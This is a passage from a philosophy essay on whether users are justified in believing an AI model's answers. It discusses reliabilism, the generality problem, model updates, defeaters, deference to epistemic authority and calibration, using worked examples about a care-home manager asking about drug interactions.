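distance(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

Each *k* is a feature of the input, and MADₖ is the median absolute difference between that feature's values and their median in the data. Dividing by MADₖ keeps features with large numbers from dominating the distance. Suppose two loan applicants differ by 10 years in age and $10,000 in income, and the MADs are 10 years and $20,000. The distance between them is 10/10 + 10,000/20,000 = 1.5. Only plausible changes count, so the faces similar to a given face include older and thinner ones but none with a third eye.

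The idea resembles *safety*, a condition that some philosophers place on knowledge. Under this condition, a person knows something only if there is no close case in which she believes it falsely. Buijsman's requirement for justification is weaker, because the close cases only have to turn out well often enough, and he expects the range of cases to be wider.

### The two medicines

Nadia believes that two uncommon medicines are safe together. Suppose all 50 of her drug questions were yes-or-no questions of this kind, and 12 of the model's 20 correct answers were "safe". The range for her belief includes every pair the model calls safe and every safe pair it misses. Each of the model's 30 errors is either an unsafe pair it called safe or a safe pair it called unsafe, so all 30 fall within the range. The process is therefore right in 12 cases out of 42, or about 29%. Even if all 20 correct answers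 had been "safe", the share would be only 40%, so her belief isn't justified.

The missed cases count for too much in this argument. A different model might rarely warn about a pair of medicines but always be right when it does. If it gives 10 correct warnings and misses 40 dangerous pairs, the process counts as 20% reliable, even though anyone who believes one of its warnings believes something true. The missed pairs are a good reason not to use this model as a safety check, but a poor reason to doubt the warnings it does give.

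If the missed cases are left out, Nadia's belief might be justified. Her model may be overcautious, with 28 of its 30 errors being false alarms. In that case, 12 of its 14 "safe" answers, the kind she has just received, are correct, or about 86%. If instead all 30 errors were pairs it wrongly called safe, only 29% of its "safe" answers would be correct, the same figure again. The model's 40% accuracy on the topic is compatible with either case, so the topic alone may not be a narrow enough range.

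Similarity between inputs is also harder to measure for questions in words than for loan applications. Hydroxyzine and hydralazine are close in spelling, but the first is an antihistamine and the second lowers blood pressure. One could instead compare medicines by their chemistry, by how often doctors prescribe them, or by how much people have written about them. The last is perhaps the most promising, because it affects what the model could have learned, but it isn't obviously a measure of how similar the questions are.

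The condition about luck applies here too. Suppose the model answers "safe" whenever it is asked about a pair of medicines, and nearly all the pairs in one small group happen to be safe. The model will be highly accurate on that group, as Fortuna is with yellow buildings, but a user who believes its answers will be no better justified than she is.

Nadia herself looks more like Athena, who relies on something that has served her well and reaches an area where it fails. If Athena's beliefs are justified, perhaps Nadia's are too. But on Buijsman's account, Athena's beliefs can be justified only because similarity doesn't depend on location. Real barns elsewhere are similar to the ones she is looking at, so they belong in the range and can outweigh the fakes, unless the area of fakes is large and varied enough to fill the range. This doesn't help Nadia, because similar drug questions are difficult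 for the model wherever people ask them. Buijsman accepts that someone who has no idea a system is unreliable in a particular case may be blameless, and may even be doing the only rational thing, but he holds that she still lacks the kind of justification reliabilists care about.

### Narrower types instead

A reliabilist could reach the same verdict by narrowing the type of process without changing the range. The relevant type would be "believing this model about rare drug interactions", with its reliability measured over all its instances. Buijsman grants that this is possible in principle but thinks it fits badly with existing theories of process types, most of which pick out broad types when a user simply believes what an AI tells her.

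James Beebe's theory, from 2004, is the exception. Beebe first requires that all members of a type solve the same information-processing problem, by the same procedure, in minds with the same basic capacities. Since many types still pass this test, he adds a statistical one. A factor *F* is *statistically relevant* to a type *A* if it changes the chance of a true belief:

P(true belief | *A* and *F*) ≠ P(true belief | *A*).

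A type is *homogeneous* if no relevant factor divides it further. The type that matters for a belief is the broadest homogeneous type that the belief belongs to.

At first, the rule works very well for Nadia's case. "Believing the model" is too broad, because the model's success rate varies with the subject of the question. The day of the week presumably doesn't affect that rate, so "believing the model about drugs on a Wednesday" is too narrow. If nothing else affects it, the rule gives "believing the model about drugs", without anyone having to decide what counts as a topic.

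But some other factor always makes a difference. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, prove that if Beebe's rule selects a type for a belief, that type is completely reliable when the belief is true and completely unreliable when it is false. Twenty of Nadia's 50 drug beliefs are true, and those 20 form a type of their own. Its success rate is 100%, which differs from the 40% for all 50, so Beebe's rule requires separating them from the other 30, whose rate is 0%. Every true belief is then justified, even one formed by wishful thinking, and every false belief is unjustified.

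Buijsman shows the same narrowing with Lyons's example of a man who "multiplies" by adding. Over pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 10, the man gets 1 answer in 100 right. From 1 to 3 he gets 1 in 9, and with only 2 and 3 he gets 1 in 4. Because each narrowing changes the rate, the rule requires another, until one type contains only 2 × 2, which he always gets right, and another contains all the other problems, which he always gets wrong.

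Dutant and Olsson try several repairs. One counts a factor as relevant only if it moves the rate across the threshold for reliability. But going from 40% to 100% crosses any threshold a reliabilist would choose, so Nadia's 20 true beliefs still form a separate group. Another repair ignores small differences, such as those below 20 percentage points. This also fails, because every rate is 50 or more points from 0%, 100% or both.

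A more promising repair comes from the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, who faced a similar problem about probability. It excludes any division that depends on knowing the outcome, such as "the beliefs that turned out true". Dutant and Olsson object with the example of a man who calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. His beliefs are unjustified, but he is much more likely to be right when there are maples nearby. We can tell whether he is near maples without knowing whether his belief is true, so the repair allows this division, and the rule may count his method as reliable there. They think the problem is fundamental to the approach. Because the rule takes into account every available fact that affects the outcome, it measures how likely this one belief was to be true in these circumstances, and a badly formed belief can be very likely to be true in lucky circumstances.

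They also consider admitting only types that correspond to natural kinds, the categories that figure in scientific laws. But different sciences divide the same event differently, and it is hard to say why one should have priority.

Finally, they show that two different types can tie for the broadest. This is less damaging than the collapse. Both types contain the belief in question, so they overlap. If the overlap counts as a subtype of each, it must have the same success rate as both, by homogeneity, and the tie does not affect the verdict.

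In *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, Kampa accepts that the main objection defeats Beebe's version but thinks a different statistical rule can avoid it.

Buijsman avoids the collapse because he chooses the range by similarity, without checking which answers were right. He also requires the range to have some minimum size, so that 2 × 2 is always grouped with other sums. But a reliabilist could also define narrow types by similarity and get the same figures. It matters more whether one narrows by similarity or by success than whether one narrows the type or the range.

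### The work the model does

All these theories leave unexplained why the topic should matter when Nadia's own part in forming the belief is always the same. Goldberg's *Relying on Others* (2010) suggests an answer, because it counts a speaker's thinking as part of the process behind a hearer's belief. The neighbor who is right about football and wrong about medicine may remember match results but guess about pills. Someone who believes him on both subjects does the same thing in her own head each time, but on Goldberg's view one belief comes partly from his remembering and the other partly from his guessing. The process then differs by topic, and we can identify that difference without looking up success rates.

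Goldberg didn't extend this treatment to mere mechanisms such as clocks, so it matters whether a language model is more like a speaker or a clock. Suppose it is enough like a speaker. Including its work in the process would still change nothing if, as Buijsman says, an AI system follows exactly the same steps for every input. That fairly describes a simple image classifier at the level of arithmetic. But remembering and guessing are both just neurons firing at a similarly low level, and we don't usually conclude that they are the same process. Many current language models also take visibly different steps on different questions, searching for documents to answer some and answering others directly.

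Suppose Nadia's model looked up 10 of her 50 drug questions in a database and got 9 right, and answered the other 40 unaided and got 11 right. If it looked up her two medicines, her belief comes from a process that is 90% reliable, but if it answered unaided, the process is 27.5% reliable. The model's 40% accuracy on the topic is an average across both processes, so it doesn't give the reliability of the one that produced her belief.

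Applied to a model, Goldberg's idea supports grouping answers by how the model produced them. This doesn't quite lead to the topic-accuracy view, because such groups can cut across topics. An unaided answer about tax may have more in common with an unaided answer about drugs than either has with an answer looked up in a database. The generality problem also applies to these groups, because "looking it up" can be understood broadly or narrowly, just as "asking the AI" can.

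### Drawing the boundary

Buijsman says the range of questions counted as one topic should be reasonably large but not too large, and describes setting it as a balancing act. That is sensible advice, but it is hardly the principled rule that Conee and Feldman demanded. Nadia's question falls under specialist matters, where the model is 70% accurate, rare drug interactions, where it is 40% accurate, and pairs involving one particular medicine, where its accuracy is unknown. Someone who wants her belief to count as justified, or as unjustified, can look for a range that gives that result. Very narrow ranges also contain too few answers to give a reliable accuracy rate.

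One response is that the boundary depends on who is talking. According to Baker-Hytch (2018), in *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, John Greco and Mark Heller hold that the conversation determines both how broad the type is and which circumstances count. In Baker-Hytch's own example, Lizzie believes it is raining because her roommate Laura has just come in and told her so. We could describe Lizzie as trusting testimony, or as trusting Laura about the weather when Laura has just been outside.

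A health inspector who asks whether Nadia should have believed the answer has drug questions in mind, while a manager deciding whether to renew the subscription is thinking of everything the staff ask. On this view, the inspector can truly say that her belief was unjustified, and the manager can truly say that it was justified. This explains why both verdicts sound right, but it doesn't help Nadia decide whether to believe the answer. Dutant and Olsson add that Goldman, Conee and Feldman all doubt whether context can always single out one type.

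Other philosophers would define the type of process without regard to the subject of the belief. According to Beddor, Kelly Becker proposes that the relevant type is the narrowest *content-neutral* process that actually played a part in causing the belief. Neutrality matters because, if we counted only beliefs in one theorem, someone who believed it on a hunch would wrongly count as reliable, merely because the theorem can't be false. Buijsman's restriction applies to the range, not the type, but it faces the same danger if "similar" contents means nearly identical ones. For example, a model that always answers "safe" about one safe pair of medicines would count as reliable merely because it is always right about that pair.

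Perhaps we don't have to choose one figure. Dutant and Olsson mention a theory by Mark Wunderlich on which justification depends on a list of reliabilities, one for each type the belief belongs to. Nadia's list would include 90.8%, 70% and 40%. But we would still have to decide how much each figure should count, which looks like the same question again.

*Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025) also makes justification depend on whether similar beliefs are or would be true, and recommends a flexible understanding of similarity. This flexibility helps with defeaters, which are information that takes away a person's justification. But the paper acknowledges that it also gives too much justification to people who learn excellent evidence for an otherwise unjustified belief and then ignore it. Suppose a pharmacist's leaflet on Nadia's desk confirms that the two medicines are safe. She reads it, ignores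 it, and still believes they are safe only because the model told her so. Her belief now agrees with good evidence, but she doesn't hold it because of that evidence.

### Updates and time

Even with the topic fixed, we still have to choose the period over which to measure accuracy. Frise (2017) argues in *The reliability problem for reliabilism* that no choice works. Reliabilists seldom specify a period, so he sets out five of the most plausible options.

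An updated model shows how much they differ. Suppose the developer replaces Nadia's model at the end of her first year. In the second year she asks 50 more questions about rare drug interactions, and the new version gets 45 right. By the tenth of these questions, nine of the ten new answers have been correct. For simplicity, only Nadia's questions count, and anything just over half counts as reliable, as it does for Frise.

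| Frise's option | Answers that count | Share correct | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduring | The record up to every moment, which must never be too low | 40% at the update | No |
| Opportune | Everything up to one special date, here the end of year two | 65 of 100 | Yes |
| Period | One fixed period, here year one | 20 of 50 | No |
| Historical | Everything up to now | 29 of 60 | No |
| Proximate | Answers from around now, here year two | 45 of 50 | Yes |

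Frise's three objections all apply to the last row. Most people would choose that row, since the old version's mistakes seem irrelevant to the new one.

The historical option illustrates two of these problems. Suppose the next two answers are also correct, bringing the record to exactly half, 31 of 62. If the thirteenth answer is right, the record becomes 32 of 63 and the process is reliable. If it is wrong, the record is 31 of 63 and the process isn't reliable. So Nadia's thirteenth belief is justified because it happens to be true, and its truth changes the status of every other belief from the same process. Frise calls this the *difference-maker problem*. A few more answers could push the record below half again and then back above it. Her beliefs would lose and regain justification without any change she could notice. This is the *instability problem*. It arises only for the historical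 and proximate options, because on the other three a process is either always reliable or never reliable.

His remaining objection is the *unnatural deduction problem*. We are confident that ordinary perceptual beliefs are justified. If justification requires reliability over a period that includes the distant future, we could deduce that perception will be reliable over that period. We could then conclude, without investigating, that most of humanity won't spend the coming centuries hooked up to machines that feed them false experiences. But nobody can learn that in this way. Similarly, someone who was sure that Nadia's beliefs on common subjects are justified could deduce that no future update will ruin the model.

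A reliabilist might respond by treating reliability as a logical relation between evidence and belief, independent of anyone's track record. Juan Comesaña has defended such a view. Frise replies that we have no good way to discover these logical probabilities, and that the view makes much of the outside world irrelevant to justification. The second point is a serious problem for AI advice, because on this view replacing a bad model with a good one would not by itself change how strongly an answer supports a belief.

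Frise's case is weaker for software than for perception or guessing. He objects that a short period close to the present is an arbitrary choice, but a model's version gives a non-arbitrary boundary, because what produces the answers changes there. One could count the answers that the current version gives, or would give, to similar questions. That range is large enough that a single answer makes hardly any difference, except when the rate is right at the threshold. The version can't be the only boundary, though, because the world changes as well. Buijsman notes that systems that had predicted demand well before the pandemic went badly wrong when people suddenly started buying face masks and hand gel. A model that nobody updates will likewise get worse at drug interactions as new medicines come onto the market.

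The problem about time doesn't favor the selection view, since its 90.8% also has to be measured over some period. If Frise is right, the problem favors theories that don't make justification depend on reliability at all. On those theories, an update that Nadia has no way of noticing can't by itself change whether she is justified in believing the next answer.

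## The view that the user's evidence decides, and whether to defer on everything

Suppose the model tells Nadia that the two medicines are safe together, and they aren't. Omar, who manages another care home, chose the same model after the same kind of comparison. He asks it the same question, gets the same wrong answer and believes it too. But last week a pharmacist told Omar that this model often gets rare drug interactions wrong, and nobody has told Nadia.

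Omar clearly shouldn't have believed the answer. Nadia's case is harder, but most people would judge her less harshly. The model's accuracy can't explain this difference, since it is the same for both. On the evidence view, people judge them differently because they had different reasons to trust the model on this question.

### What the warning does

The pharmacist's warning is a *defeater*, because it takes away whatever justification Omar had. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* distinguishes two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a stronger reason to believe the contrary. If Omar had read a leaflet saying that the two medicines interact dangerously, it would have rebutted the model's answer. An *undercutting* defeater indicates that one's evidence doesn't properly support the belief. In Grundmann's example, Fred believes that some widgets are red because they look red, until a trustworthy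 colleague tells him that they are under red light. The widgets may still be red, but their looking red no longer gives Fred a reason to believe it, however often he looks again. The warning undercuts the model's answer in the same way, so Omar can't regain his justification by asking the model again.

Undercutting can also be partial. A pharmacist who had tested the model would give Omar a much stronger reason for doubt than a rumor at a staff meeting would.

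Reliabilists can accept most of this. Goldman's 1988 conditions already exclude a person who is justified in believing her method is unreliable, so a selection theorist can say that Nadia's belief is justified and Omar's isn't. A topic-accuracy theorist can say that neither belief was justified to begin with and only Nadia has an excuse.

Misleading warnings are a bigger problem for the topic-accuracy view. Suppose the pharmacist was thinking of an older version of the model, and the current one gets 95% of these questions right, but Omar can't know this. Most people would still say he should heed the warning, so a source's accuracy on the topic isn't enough to justify believing it. Whether accuracy is necessary is more controversial.

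### A method she would be justified in trusting

In *Why Does Justification Matter?*, Weiner (2005) defends *meta-reliabilism*, the view that a person is justified in believing something when she arrived at it by a method that she would be justified in believing reliable. The method doesn't have to be reliable, and she doesn't have to have thought about whether it is. Weiner contrasts this with *reliabilist warrant*, which requires a method that is in fact reliable. Both definitions also require that nothing override the belief's good standing, as a more reliable method with the opposite result would.

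He illustrates the difference with clocks. One woman looks at a working clock that reads six. Another has the same experiences, but her clock has stopped. Only the first has reliabilist warrant for believing it is six o'clock. Weiner thinks justification depends entirely on a person's experience, so either both women are justified or neither is. The same would apply to Nadia and a twin who had the same experiences but whose model, unknown to her, gave excellent advice about drugs.

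Alston objected that believing something on inadequate grounds is a bad move in the "truth-seeking game", even if the believer isn't to blame. Weiner replies that if a standard for beliefs should be judged only by how well it leads to truth, then the best standard is truth itself, and reliability is much worse. Alston doesn't want that result, because he thinks justification must depend at least partly on the believer's perspective. Weiner concludes that a good standard must do well both at guaranteeing truth and at depending only on information the believer has.

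He defends the second requirement by comparing justification to advice. Nadia can't follow the advice "Believe the model only where it is reliable", excellent as it sounds, unless she can tell where that is. She can follow the evidence view, because it requires her to respond to what she knows.

Weiner's formula defines justification in terms of what a person would be *justified* in believing. He admits that this is circular, and plans to remove the circularity by first defining justification through experience alone. The word "method" also raises the more familiar generality problem. Nadia would be justified in believing that asking the model is a reliable method, but perhaps not that asking it about rare drug interactions is. The problem is less severe here than for a reliabilist, who has to choose between several correct success rates. An evidence theorist can take everything Nadia knows,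 including what her comparison covered, and ask how strongly it supports this particular answer.

### When "reliable in general" supports "right here"

Confidence of about 90% would suit an answer drawn at random from Nadia's thousand, but she can see that this one is about drugs, and the model's overall accuracy is little evidence of its accuracy on drug questions. With its other answers unchanged, the model would have scored 88.8% overall if it had got all 50 drug questions wrong, and 93.8% if it had got them all right. Someone who knows only that a model is right "about 90% of the time" therefore can't tell whether it gets every drug question wrong or every one right.

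Nadia learns even less from her own comparison. She could score the models only on questions whose answers she already knew, which are likely to be common ones, so she couldn't test the models on the questions she most needs help with.

In a related argument, Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, concludes that a track record alone can't justify scientists in believing that a deep learning model is reliable, though he thinks other grounds can. Deep learning is the kind of machine learning behind language models. Developers usually test such a model on new examples from the same source as its training data, so a high score is good evidence about more examples of that sort. However, models with equally good scores can behave very differently in use, and in many fields unusual cases are common enough, taken together, that a test set will miss a lot of them. Scientists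 also can't inspect a model's workings to find out where it will fail.

This conclusion seems too strong for Nadia's common questions, which are much like the ones she tested, but it fits her drug questions well. A good record supports the belief that the model is right about a particular question to the extent that she has reason to think the question resembles the ones in the record, or that any differences don't matter.

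The same gap exists with human experts. According to *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025), expertise covers a whole field, but an expert's *authority* on a particular question depends on whether her belief about it is well founded. A cardiologist can be an expert and still have a poorly founded opinion about one drug. A patient who has established that the cardiologist is an expert therefore still has to find out whether her opinion about that drug is well founded.

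### Knowing that models are uneven, but not where

Suppose Nadia has read that language models are good at some subjects and bad at others, without learning which. This should make some difference, but it can't defeat everything she believes on the model's word. Doctors and encyclopedias are uneven too, and if knowing this were enough to defeat a belief, hardly anyone could learn anything from anyone else.

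If she knows that the model's accuracy is 96% on one of her three subjects, 80% on another and 40% on the third, but not which is which, her confidence in the drug answer should be the average, 72%. She may also suspect that a model does worst on subjects that few people write about. If she thinks it 60% likely that drugs are the 40% subject, 30% likely that they are the 80% subject and 10% likely that they are the 96% subject, her confidence should fall to about 58%. Her confidence in answers on common subjects should fall much less, because her test covered those subjects.

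Weiner evaluates a belief separately from what the believer did. A stupid person who can't weigh the evidence and a lazy one who doesn't bother may end up with the same badly supported belief. Their beliefs are equally bad, but only the lazy person can be criticized for their conduct. Similarly, if Nadia had a duty to investigate and didn't, her conduct can be criticized. Whether or not she had that duty, her belief about the medicines is poorly supported, because her evidence includes the fact that she never tried the model on questions like this.

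Investigating would take little effort, because she could learn a lot by asking the model just five drug questions and having a pharmacist mark the answers. A model that is right 40% of the time would get all five right in about 1% of such tests, compared with about 77% for a model that is right 95% of the time. Such a test is even more useful if, as Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots*, chatbots pose a new challenge for the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources.

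The evidence view can be defended against the worry that it rewards ignorance. Nadia's brother, who picked the model for its logo, has no defeater, because he has never heard that models are uneven. But his beliefs still aren't justified under Weiner's formula, because he wouldn't be justified in believing that the model is reliable about anything.

The case of Priya, a third manager, is harder. A pharmacist told her, sincerely but mistakenly, that the model is excellent on drug interactions. On the evidence view, her belief about the two medicines is justified even though the model gets most such questions wrong, while on the topic-accuracy view it is not. Both sides already agree about the facts of the case, so more facts wouldn't settle the disagreement. But Priya has already talked to a pharmacist and, like Renée in the demon example, has no obvious alternative, which counts in favor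 of the evidence view.

### Putting one's own judgment aside

If a user has good evidence that a model is better than she is at some subject, what should she do with her own opinions about it? Philosophers have argued about this for human experts, and *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) surveys the debate.

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) defends *preemption*, the view that an authority's belief gives me a reason that replaces my own reasons instead of adding to them. I am justified in treating someone this way if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing her than by working it out myself. The authority doesn't have to be human. Zagzebski mentions navigation systems, and a review of her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* notes that the book allows even a strategy to count as an authority.

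A person still has the replaced reasons. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains this with Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver is still in a hurry and still doesn't want a ticket, but neither reason affects the decision.

The main argument for preemption is the *track-record argument*, which Zagzebski takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do across a range of cases, and in each case I make up my own mind and then give some extra weight to the authority's verdict. In the cases where this leads me to agree with the authority, my error rate will be the same as the authority's, but in the cases where I still disagree, I will keep my own, higher error rate. So I can match the authority's record only by following it every time.

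Suppose Nadia would get 85% of the 800 common questions right by herself, and the model would get 96% right. If the questions are yes-or-no and the two make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on about 142. The model will be right on about 115 of those and Nadia on about 27. If she can't tell which 27, she will do worse by keeping her own answer when they disagree.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green only about 75% of the time, and if their guesses are otherwise unconnected to the light, they are right 62.5% of the time.

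Raz starts from a *range of cases* in which the authority does better, and he assumes that no other relevant information is available. The model has a better record than Nadia on common subjects, and probably over the whole thousand questions, but it does worse than chance on yes-or-no drug questions. As Jäger says, authority is relative to a domain. Authority also requires a substantial advantage, so a source that is right 80% of the time isn't normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. So even a firm believer in preemption has no reason to tell Nadia to defer to the model on everything.

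The philosopher Arnon Keren, who otherwise supports preemption, objects that the track-record argument considers only believing or disbelieving what an authority says, and overlooks suspending judgment. Zagzebski replies that the authority can also suspend judgment, by saying that the matter is inconclusive, and that one should then do the same. That is a good reply if the source says this when it should, but Nadia's model gave a definite answer to all 50 drug questions. If a true belief scores 1, a false belief −1 and suspended judgment 0, believing all 50 answers scores 20 − 30 = −10, so she would do better to suspend judgment on every one.

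Zagzebski grants that someone who hates falsehood more than she loves truth should suspend judgment more often. If a false belief is *k* times as bad as a true one is good, believing is worthwhile only when the chance of truth is above *k*/(*k* + 1). With *k* at 9, the threshold is 90%. The model's common answers are well above it and its overall figure is just above it, but its tax answers, at 80%, are below it. A cautious user who went by the overall figure would believe the tax answers too.

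### Adding the verdict to one's own reasons

Lackey rejects preemption altogether. She thinks we should treat experts as advisors and weigh their word as evidence alongside everything else we know. Jurors do this when the prosecution and the defense each call an expert witness.

Lackey replies to the track-record argument that someone who weighs the evidence can match the authority's record, as long as they give the authority's advice enough weight that it always prevails. She adds that they might even do better by following the authority except when they are certain that it is wrong or when what it says is highly doubtful. Zagzebski says that if a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, a patient may stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey answers that the patient can see that the advice is absurd only by comparing it with other things they know, which is the sort of weighing that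 preemption was supposed to exclude.

Grundmann defends a more limited form of preemption. He argues that an expert has most likely considered whatever evidence a layperson has and assessed it more accurately. A layperson who adds her own evidence to the expert's verdict risks counting it twice or misjudging it. She also can't treat the verdict's seeming absurdity as a reason against it, since true claims sometimes seem absurd to people who don't know the subject. In his example, a logic student is sure that an argument is invalid, but the instructor says it is valid and has no time to explain. Grundmann holds that the student should take the instructor's word for it.

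But Grundmann thinks this applies only when there is no reason to believe that the layperson has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is speaking outside her area, or that the evidence allows several equally rational answers. And an expert's verdict replaces only reasons within the expert's subject. The pharmacist's warning is about the model's reliability, so Omar can use it without knowing any pharmacology. If Nadia remembers that a resident fainted after taking both medicines, she can use that too, unless she has already told the model. Grundmann and Lackey would therefore give Omar and Nadia much the same advice in these cases.

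They differ more over what to do when one's own opinion agrees with the authority's. Jäger reports an argument by Katherine Dormandy that two independent reasons for a belief support it better than one. Nadia's common questions bear this out. On the same assumptions as before, when she and the model agree, the answer is correct about 99.3% of the time. When they disagree, the model is correct about 81% of the time. If she puts her own judgment aside, she will be 96% confident in both cases. She will get just as many answers right as someone who weighs the evidence well, but she won't know which 142 answers are most worth checking. (If she learned what she knows from the same websites as the model, their agreement is worth less.)

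This doesn't help with the two medicines, because Nadia has no opinion about them to replace or to add. According to Jäger, some moderate critics accept preemption when a layperson is completely clueless and knows that the authority is highly reliable. Nadia is clueless about drug interactions, but she doesn't know whether the model is reliable about them.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the debate to AI and sides with the total evidence view. He thinks that AI makes the usual problems with preemption worse. For instance, people who have seen a system succeed many times may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. Lange proposes that a user should defer by default to a system that has shown itself to be reliable and better placed than she is, but should withhold or reconsider deference in four circumstances:

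1. The question lies outside the domain for which the system has been validated (domain mismatch).
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Omar's warning falls under the second condition. The first matters more for Nadia, because it applies even though nobody has warned her. At best, her comparison validated the model on the kinds of question it included. On Lange's account, if nobody else has validated the model on rare drug interactions, she should not defer to it there.

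That seems right for a question about medicines, but it needs a clear definition of "validated domain". Lange's best examples are medical imaging systems that do one narrow job and have gone through rigorous clinical tests. A general-purpose language model's domain has no obvious boundary. A developer might test a model on thousands of medical questions, very few of them about rare drug interactions, and report that it does well in "medicine". The certifiers that Schmidt and Blatt propose could draw narrower boundaries, but a user who relied on the developer's broad label would have the same problem as one who relied on the overall figure.

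Lange's view is also closer to preemption than its name suggests. The user defers except in the four circumstances, and the first and last of these closely resemble Grundmann's own exceptions.

### Can a model be an authority at all?

Lange's proposal assumes that some AI systems are epistemic authorities. He credits the case for this to Rico Hauswald's *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025). As Lange describes Hauswald's functional approach, an authority is something better placed than we are to provide reliable knowledge, whether or not it has beliefs. Lange adds that some systems already do the work of human authorities, outperform them in particular areas, and relate to their users much as experts relate to laypeople. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) similarly hold in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that an AI system can give justified outputs without understanding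 truth, as long as it tracks the truth reliably.

Others deny that this is enough. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue that AI systems, however accurate their predictions, lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. They think a person who uses an AI system properly can form a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority. According to *New Publication*, the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's announcement of the paper, AI by itself can have only weak authority, in certain contexts. Mizrahi (2025) replies directly to Hauswald in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, using "bullshit" in the philosophical sense of talk produced without concern for whether it is true. Mizrahi also argues that language models can't be authorities because they can't take responsibility or be held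 accountable.

Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, think that critics of the comparison between AI and experts often mistake its purpose. It is meant to establish that AI can be a source of authority, and a source of authority needn't be an expert.

Much of this dispute makes no difference to Nadia. If she has good evidence that the model is right about common subjects 96% of the time, she has good reason to believe its answers about them, whether or not it understands anything. Accountability may be more relevant, because it can affect her evidence. A pharmacist who could lose her license for a careless answer has a strong motive to say when a question is beyond her, so a pharmacist's prompt answer is some evidence that she is competent to give it. Nadia can't assume that the model's answers carry the same evidence, and on drug questions they evidently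 don't.

### Counting the overrides

One way to compare policies of deference is to count how many of the 1,000 questions a user would get right under each. If Nadia always follows the model, she gets 908 right. If she instead takes the 50 drug questions to a source that is right 95% of the time, such as a good pharmacist, she can expect 47.5 correct answers on those rather than 20, which raises her total to 935.5.

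That assumes she recognizes every drug question as one to send elsewhere and trusts the model on all the others. Real users will miss some of the model's weak spots and distrust it on some topics it handles well. Suppose she sends only 40 of the drug questions to the pharmacist, but also becomes suspicious of the model in general and sometimes replaces its answers on common subjects with her own. Sending a drug question to the pharmacist raises the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 95%, so she gains 40 × 0.55 = 22 correct answers. Each needless override lowers the chance from 96% to 85%, a loss of 0.11, so 22/0.11 = 200 of them would cancel the gain.

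| Policy | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always follow the model | 908 |
| Send all 50 drug questions to the pharmacist | 935.5 |
| Send 40 drug questions, no needless overrides | 930 |
| Send 40 drug questions, 100 needless overrides | 919 |
| Send 40 drug questions, 200 needless overrides | 908 |
| Send 40 drug questions, 400 needless overrides | 886 |

Two hundred is only a quarter of the common questions. Because there are 16 common questions for every drug question, overriding helps only if Nadia does it at more than 3.2 times the rate on drug questions as on common ones, which is the ratio of 80% to 25%. Lackey's advice to follow an authority unless its answer is highly doubtful therefore works only if the user's doubts are concentrated where the model is weak. How well people manage this is an empirical matter (see "How studies measure appropriate reliance").

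She also needs a better source to consult. If Nadia had no pharmacist and answered those 40 drug questions by tossing a coin, she would gain only 4 correct answers, and 37 needless overrides would be enough to cancel that gain.

So far, every mistake has counted the same. If a mistake about medicines is ten times as bad as a mistake on a common subject, sending 40 drug questions to the pharmacist is worth 220 correct answers on common subjects. Even if Nadia then overrode the model on all 800 common questions, she would lose only 88 correct answers. So when the stakes are this uneven, a user can be much too suspicious of a model and still do better than one who always follows it.

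With equal stakes, though, general suspicion is harmful. Omar knows from the pharmacist's warning which questions to send elsewhere, and if he asks the same thousand questions as Nadia, doing so could gain him 27.5 correct answers. Nadia has heard only that models are uneven. If she responds by overriding the model on a random tenth of her drug questions and a random tenth of her common ones, she can expect to gain 2.75 correct answers on the drug questions and lose 8.8 on the common ones.

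## What calibration can guarantee for a topic or a single answer

A confidence figure on each answer might help Nadia more than a general warning that models are more reliable on some topics than others. Suppose the answer about the two medicines reads "safe, 91% confident". If that figure is calibrated, about 91% of the answers that carry it are correct. But those answers may cover many topics, and Nadia wants to know how likely the model is to be right about drugs or, better still, about this question. Whether any guarantee can be that specific is partly a mathematical question, and much of the mathematical part has a known answer.

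### Reliable degrees of belief

A figure like 91% suits a degree of belief, or *credence*, better than outright belief. A credence of 0.91 is neither true nor false, so reliabilists can't measure the reliability of credences by the share that are true and need another measure.

Dunn (2015), in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, argues against measuring a process's reliability by how close its credences come to the truth on average. Suppose one process detects a blue patch in a tree and gives a credence of 0.95 that there is a blue jay, and there is one 95% of the time. A second detects a red patch and gives a credence of 0.7 that there is a cardinal, and there is one 70% of the time, since the patch is sometimes berries. A third detects the blue patch but gives the blue jay a credence of only 0.6. If the penalty is the squared distance from the truth, the average penalties are 0.0475, 0.21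 and 0.17. The third process therefore scores better than the second, even though the third underrates good evidence and the second responds to weaker evidence exactly as it should.

Dunn concludes that a reliable process is a well-calibrated one. The first two processes are then perfectly reliable and the third isn't. To rule out luck, he also counts cases that could easily have happened. For example, a professor lies to every other student who asks him a question, and Jane always happens to ask on a truthful turn. Her beliefs are all true, but her method is unreliable because she could easily have asked on a turn when he lied.

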